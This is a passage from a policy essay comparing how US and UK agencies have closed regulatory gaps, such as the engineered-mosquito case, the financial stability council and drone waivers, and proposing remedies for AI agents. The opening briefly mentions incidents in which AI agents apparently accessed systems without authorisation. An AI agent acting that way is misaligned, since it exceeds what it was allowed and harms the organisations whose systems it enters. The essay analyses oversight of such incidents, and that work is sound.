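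The incidents support much of this argument. An identifiable organisation was behind each one, and nobody had to argue over what kind of object the agent was, as officials had with duck boats and the rocket barge. Narayan also told Parliament that existing good practice, including the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If so, the organisations needed to run their tests better, and a new regulator for agents might have added little.

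But Narayan was describing advice, which the organisations were free to ignore. General law mostly applies after a loss, and it often requires proof of intent or damage. The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A victim could still sue the company for carelessness, which does not require intent, so Fischer and Presta go too far when they conclude that nobody is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. The State Department would struggle even with such a suit, since it processed none of the 20 visa applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

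The general law also works only if officials can reach the defendant. The Commons committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A large company will usually cooperate because it has customers and revenue to lose. Someone who runs a downloaded model from an uncooperative country has much less reason to, and a British regulator could do little more about that person than the Coast Guard can about a foreign freighter beyond the 12-mile line.

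## How have gaps between agencies been closed, and what did it cost?

Governments have mostly tried to close gaps by getting existing agencies to work together, because power usually shifts between agencies only after a disaster. Agreements between agencies cost the least but are the easiest to ignore. Creating councils, merging agencies, or making one agency responsible by default costs more and has had mixed results.

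The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi compared the tools and preferred coordination to merger. Freeman had worked on several of their examples in the White House, so she was partly judging her own work. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based its Recommendation 2012-5, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (ACUS, 2012), on their research. ACUS urged agencies to identify the areas they share, write down how they will coordinate in them, and let an outside office such as GAO assess the costs and benefits.

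### Agreements between agencies

Agencies use memoranda of understanding to record who will do what. In a 1954 memorandum, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the FTC agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case over a prescription drug advertisement. Most such memoranda are under ten pages, and courts generally cannot enforce them.

Freeman and Rossi's best example is the permitting of power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The department and eight other agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the nine agencies negotiated a replacement, with a White House office taking part. It set deadlines, created a single record for each application and gave the lead to whichever agency managed the land or was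 the main regulator. The first agreement had taken little effort to sign, but the delays continued for three years under it.

ACUS warns, as do Freeman and Rossi, that agencies neglect their agreements. In 2012 ACUS suggested that agreements include measures of progress and end dates that force a review. In June 2026 it repeated both suggestions in *Adoption of Recommendations* (ACUS, 2026) and added that each agreement needs an official responsible for it. It reported that agencies have hundreds of agreements but no uniform framework for negotiating or monitoring them.

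An agreement between agencies can improve a handoff, but it cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld. It can also widen a gap, as the 1983 agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard did for seamen on inspected vessels.

### A lead agency

Naming a lead agency settles who must move first. The other agencies advise, and the lead agency's freedom to ignore them varies by statute. Freeman and Rossi arrange the possibilities by strength:

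- The EPA "may consult" any federal agency about a pesticide application, which it could probably do anyway.
- Before issuing pesticide regulations, it must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services for their views, and publish its response to any timely comments.
- The federal energy commission must adopt other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence unless they conflict with its legal duties.
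- The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste without the EPA's consent.

The stronger requirements make it harder for a lead agency to overlook a hazard outside its expertise, but they also let more agencies delay or block a decision.

### The mosquito that changed agencies

In 2011 the British company Oxitec applied to test genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. The males carry a gene that kills their offspring, so releasing enough of them shrinks the population that spreads dengue and Zika. The insect fit no existing category. It worked like a pesticide, but American law defines animal drugs broadly, to include things that affect the body of an animal, and a mosquito is an animal.

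Before 1975, the FDA and the EPA shared power over products that met the definitions of both a drug and a pesticide. Congress tried to end the overlap by excluding animal drugs from the definition of a pesticide, but the definition of a drug was so broad that it could cover almost anything that kills a mosquito. The two agencies generally agreed that the EPA should handle mosquito killers, and it did, but the engineered mosquito went to the FDA's veterinary centre.

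The FDA took until August 2016 to conclude, in its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2016), that the trial would not significantly affect the environment. The local mosquito board then put the trial on the November ballot, and residents of the neighbourhood chosen for it voted against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes* (2020).

In October, the FDA (2017) published guidance that divided responsibility for mosquito products by purpose. The EPA regulates a product as a pesticide if it is meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes. The FDA regulates it as a drug if it is meant to reduce the virus inside a mosquito or prevent disease in people. Congress passed no law to make this change, and the guidance is not binding.

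Oxitec applied to the EPA but withdrew its application in November 2018. The Congressional Research Service attributed the withdrawal to local opposition, while WGCU News' *GMO Mosquito Application Withdrawn* (2018) reported that the company planned to reapply with a newer version. The EPA approved a trial of that version in April 2020. It dates the first releases in Florida to late April 2021, about ten years after the original application.

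The second review was faster than the first, but it concerned a different insect and followed years of study of its predecessor, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which agency is better. The EPA's *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies* explains that the agency barred Oxitec from releasing mosquitoes within 500 metres of sewage plants, livestock operations or certain orchards, because antibiotics there might switch off the lethal gene. The company also had to sample the population weekly and stop if any engineered females survived. Florida and California could still refuse trials on their territory.

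The permit expired in 2024. The EPA (2026) announced in May 2026 that no releases of engineered mosquitoes were authorised in the United States. The transfer made clear which agency was responsible for this product, but the product has not come into general use.

The 2017 guidance also left a boundary that depends on what a company says its product is for. A bacterium that stops mosquitoes reproducing is a pesticide, while one that stops them carrying dengue is a drug. A company that wants to claim both effects may ask either agency, and the two consult each other.

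The FDA (2025) still lists the document as guidance. In a 2026 overview of the biotechnology framework, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, described oversight as having both duplication and gaps (NSCEB (2026)). NSCEB's *Modernizing Animal Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) lists three agencies that may still claim authority over an engineered insect. It recommends that Congress make the EPA responsible for pest control, the Department of Agriculture for other insects' effects on animal health, and the FDA for food safety. A similar plan for livestock stalled after 2020, partly because the FDA and the Department of Agriculture disagreed over jurisdiction.

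### Joint rules

Two agencies can also write one rule together. In 2009 American carmakers faced three overlapping standards. NHTSA regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, the EPA was about to regulate greenhouse gases in grams per mile, and California had its own greenhouse-gas standard, which 13 other states had adopted. The Obama administration got the two federal agencies to write matching standards, and California agreed to accept them. Manufacturers could then build a single national fleet, and they promised not to sue.

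To write a joint rule, NHTSA and the EPA had to reconcile different computer models and different statutes. For example, NHTSA can let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of meeting its standard, but the EPA cannot. Freeman and Rossi considered the result worth the effort. Joint rules were rare, however, making up 139 of the 3,572 rules that agencies issued in 2010.

A joint rule is harder to change than a memorandum because agencies must go through public comment to change it, but it still depends on both agencies wanting it. The two agencies later returned to writing separate rules, and in February 2026 the EPA rescinded its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles.

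A simpler arrangement, in which one agency writes the rules and others enforce them, may better suit machines that cross domains. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration writes the rules for dangerous cargo, and the FAA, FMCSA and other transport agencies enforce them in their own sectors, so the same agency's rules cover a drum of solvent on a truck and on an aircraft. This arrangement is easier than most because all these agencies answer to the Secretary of Transportation.

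### A council for the financial system

The insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed in September 2008. One of its units had sold credit default swaps, contracts to cover other firms' losses on debt, and could not meet its obligations when the housing market fell. The government committed up to about $182 billion to rescue the company and eventually recovered the money.

State insurance regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, but not the unit that sold the swaps. A 2000 statute kept federal market regulators away from most swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small agency for savings banks, oversaw the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. But the official inquiry into the financial crisis found that the office lacked the ability to supervise a firm of that size and had not recognised the danger in the swaps.

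In 2010 Congress abolished the thrift office, gave the market regulators power over swaps and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators have votes. It can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules, and the regulator must then act or explain in writing why it will not. With a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can also place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

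The council used that second power on AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and on MetLife in 2014. GE Capital sold much of its business and left the list in 2016. MetLife sued, and a federal judge removed it from the list, also in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company on the list.

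Supporters can reasonably say that GE Capital shrank and that AIG was smaller and safer when the council released it. Critics can say that the council took three years to identify the firm that had prompted its creation, and that a change of administration was enough to reverse its approach. Neither side can show what would have happened without the council.

The council's power to recommend had a clearer effect on money market funds, a kind of savings product that had suffered a run in 2008. After the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) failed to agree on new rules in 2012, the council proposed recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014. The reforms did not remove the risk, and investors ran from some of the funds again in 2020.

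The council also left the regulators separate. ACUS cited a 2011 GAO review that found seven of nine financial regulators had no written policy for coordinating their rules. When the SEC (2026) announced another agreement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in March 2026, it blamed decades of "regulatory turf wars" between the two agencies.

### Merging agencies, and splitting one

Congress rarely merges regulators. It declined to combine the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2010, and it left food safety divided among agencies when it reformed food safety law soon afterwards. Freeman and Rossi explain that congressional committees would lose agencies they oversee in a merger, and that interest groups grow used to the existing division.

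The main exception is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress formed from parts of more than 40 agencies after the attacks of September 2001. Disputes over drug smuggling and immigration continued, and GAO warned that they could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A merger does give the disputing offices a common boss, which the FAA and the Coast Guard lack. But it takes years of reorganisation and removes a second agency that might have noticed a mistake.

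On 19 May 2010, 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar instead ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three. The revenue office moved first, that October. A year later, one new bureau took over leasing and another took over safety.

The split addressed the conflict of interest, since inspectors no longer worked for the office that collected money from drilling, but it did not supply expertise. In 2012 GAO reported that the reorganisation was complete but that Interior still had trouble hiring and training staff, and in 2016 it found long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement. The split also created a new handoff, because one bureau reviews a company's exploration plan and another approves the drilling permit.

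New rules may have mattered more than splitting the agency. In October 2010 Interior began to require the kind of pressure test that the Macondo crew had misread. The old agency already had the power to require it without being split. Disasters the size of Macondo are too rare for anyone to measure how much either change reduced the risk.

### National preemption

Preemption removes conflicts between states, but it does not close gaps by itself and can open new ones. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act barred states from using their consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements. Passengers have since depended on the Department of Transportation for protection that state attorneys general had tried to provide.

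A narrower form of preemption displaces state law only where a federal agency has acted. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker for not fitting a propeller guard after a boat's propeller struck and killed his wife. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it, but the Supreme Court ruled that this decision did not bar the lawsuit. The Court had taken the same approach to OSHA and Rig 52 in January of that year.

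AI companies want the broader form. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal government displaced state laws on reporting AI incidents before it had a working reporting requirement of its own, it would create a gap where several states now have a rule.

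### A default owner

Lawmakers can instead give one agency authority over everything that no other agency covers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission comes close to this for household goods, since its statute covers consumer products in general but excludes those with their own regulator, such as cars, aircraft, boats and drugs.

When self-balancing "hoverboards" began catching fire in 2015, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could act without anyone first deciding whether they were vehicles. It told sellers which safety standard it expected them to meet, and in July 2016 companies recalled about 501,000 boards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, burning or exploding.

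The commission was clearly responsible for the hazard, but it acted after the hoverboards were in people's homes. It generally cannot require approval before sale, and it covers about 15,000 kinds of product on a budget of roughly $150 million a year. An agency that is responsible by default takes on hazards that other agencies did not want, so its workload grows even if its staff does not. The commission's authority is also limited by its statute, which covers an "article", a word that fits a hoverboard better than software a family rents online.

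A less demanding version requires the default owner to respond but leaves the rule-writing to others. Freeman and Rossi mention a committee that recommends to the EPA which chemicals should be tested. The EPA must act on each recommendation or publish its reasons for not acting. The same duty would cover *power without duty* gaps, because an agency could still decline to regulate but would have to explain why.

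### Did the temporary permissions last?

Congress and the agencies have mostly handled rockets, drones and trucks with temporary measures.

| Temporary measure | What had followed by early December 2026 | Permanent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety zones for rockets beyond 12 nautical miles (2021) | Lapsed in 2024; Congress revived them until September 2032 | No |
| Uncrewed landing barges, under section 11504 (2022) | Must end by June 2028 if the pilot began on time | No |
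| Space certification pilot (2026) | Four participants | No |
| Individual waivers for drones flying beyond the operator's sight | FAA proposed Part 108 in 2025 but had not published a final rule | Close |
| Beacons instead of warning triangles on trucks (2025) | Repeated waivers, then a five-year exemption | No, though the House truck bill would make one |

The drone waivers have come closest to closing a gap, and Congress had set the FAA a deadline. The other measures mostly let companies keep operating without anyone having to decide what comes next. Once a company has a waiver, it has less reason to press for a rule, and the agency can always say it needs more data.

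Under pesticide law, by contrast, a company can test a product under a trial permit but generally needs a registration before it can sell it. MosquitoMate, which infects male mosquitoes with a bacterium that makes their matings fail, tested one of its products under a trial permit, applied for registration in March 2020 and received it in April 2024. The four-year process was slow, but it gave the company a lasting approval, with conditions on quality control and monitoring. The EPA could move the product from a trial permit to a lasting approval because Congress had already created the permanent category.

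### What could carry over to AI agents

**A joint advice desk.** Britain's four digital regulators ran a one-year trial through their cooperation forum from April 2024, in which a company could put one question to all of them and get one informal answer. In the United States, three agencies planned a pilot web tool to tell developers which of them may regulate a modified microbe, according to Feedstuffs' *EPA, FDA and USDA issue joint biotechnology regulatory plan*. Such desks cost little and help honest companies with *an object that fits no category*. The main objection is that they help only companies that ask, and their answers are not binding. The British desk included no health regulator, so it could have given only a partial answer about an autonomous agent that orders medicine.

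The EU has a single AI law that applies across sectors, although it has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI authority that would, among other jobs, have looked for gaps in regulators' responsibilities. The government did not support the bill, and it has not become law. Opponents of such laws argue that existing regulators know their sectors better. That argument is weaker against the gap review, which needs no new power over companies. The existing forum could do the review if health regulators joined it.

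**Identity and registration.** In 2024 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual AI systems, which could carry information such as who runs a system and whether it has caused incidents. Early in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for identifying and authorising AI agents. Mastercard marks purchases made by agents. No country requires a general register.

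Even if criminals did not register their agents, shops, banks and websites could refuse any agent without an identifier. Privacy is a harder problem, because a permanent public identifier could let strangers track what a person's agent buys and reads. Remote ID partly avoids this for drones, because only officials can match a drone's number to its owner. Doing the same for agents would require a trusted issuer, which the open internet still lacks.

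**Shared incident reporting.** GovAI and others are pressing for better reporting of AI incidents because the state laws passed so far would probably not cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face. A reporting duty triggered by what an agent does, such as entering a system without permission, would cover such cases before anyone is hurt.

Aviation has a model for collecting reports that companies would prefer to keep quiet. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes from pilots, controllers and others on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally does not penalise people who promptly report an accidental violation. People trust NASA partly because it does not regulate aviation. The objection is that confidential reports can hide a company's failures from its victims. A confidential channel for near misses would therefore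 have to be paired with a public duty to report actual intrusions.

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed an independent national board to investigate algorithms, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, but nobody has created one. The nearest American attempt was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 to study major hacking incidents. It published three reports, including one that criticized Microsoft, but it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

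That history favours a board that Congress creates and gives the power to demand logs. Companies would object to outsiders seeing confidential models and security flaws, and regulators could ignore the board's advice, as duck-boat regulators ignored much of the NTSB's. But an investigator with access to every company's logs could reconstruct a mistake that crossed a bank, a pharmacy and a software host. Of the five proposals, this one and incident reporting deal most directly with *missing information*, the gap that agents seem to produce most often.

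### What closing every gap would cost

The general objection to all these remedies is that they add costs and that companies will take new products elsewhere or never build them. NSCEB argues that regulatory hurdles are the main reason only a few engineered animals have reached the American market. Duplicate requirements have already accumulated in cybersecurity, where the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report incidents, run by 22 agencies, in 2023. A separate duty to report AI incidents could easily add another, and a company under attack would spend the first days filling in forms.

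The evidence that regulation hinders innovation comes largely from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and NSCEB relied heavily on developers' accounts. The complaint is still plausible, but it supports clearer jurisdiction rather than the lighter regulation some companies want. NSCEB asks Congress to say which agency decides each question, while still regulating engineered animals, because uncertainty over jurisdiction also costs developers money. The same vagueness that makes a company ask three agencies whether its mosquito is a drug can leave a hazard with no agency responsible for it. A single incident report form sent to every agency concerned would answer most of the objection about duplication.

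An agency can also close a gap without writing a rule. If it has a duty to consider a hazard and publicly decides that the hazard is too small to regulate, the public knows whom to hold responsible. Suppose a government finds 200 hazards that no agency is responsible for, a full rule costs $5 million to write and enforce, and a review costs $100,000. Writing 200 rules would cost $1 billion. Reviewing all 200 hazards and writing rules for the ten worst would cost $70 million. The saving depends on reviewers being able to identify the ten worst, often before the machines involved have hurt anyone.
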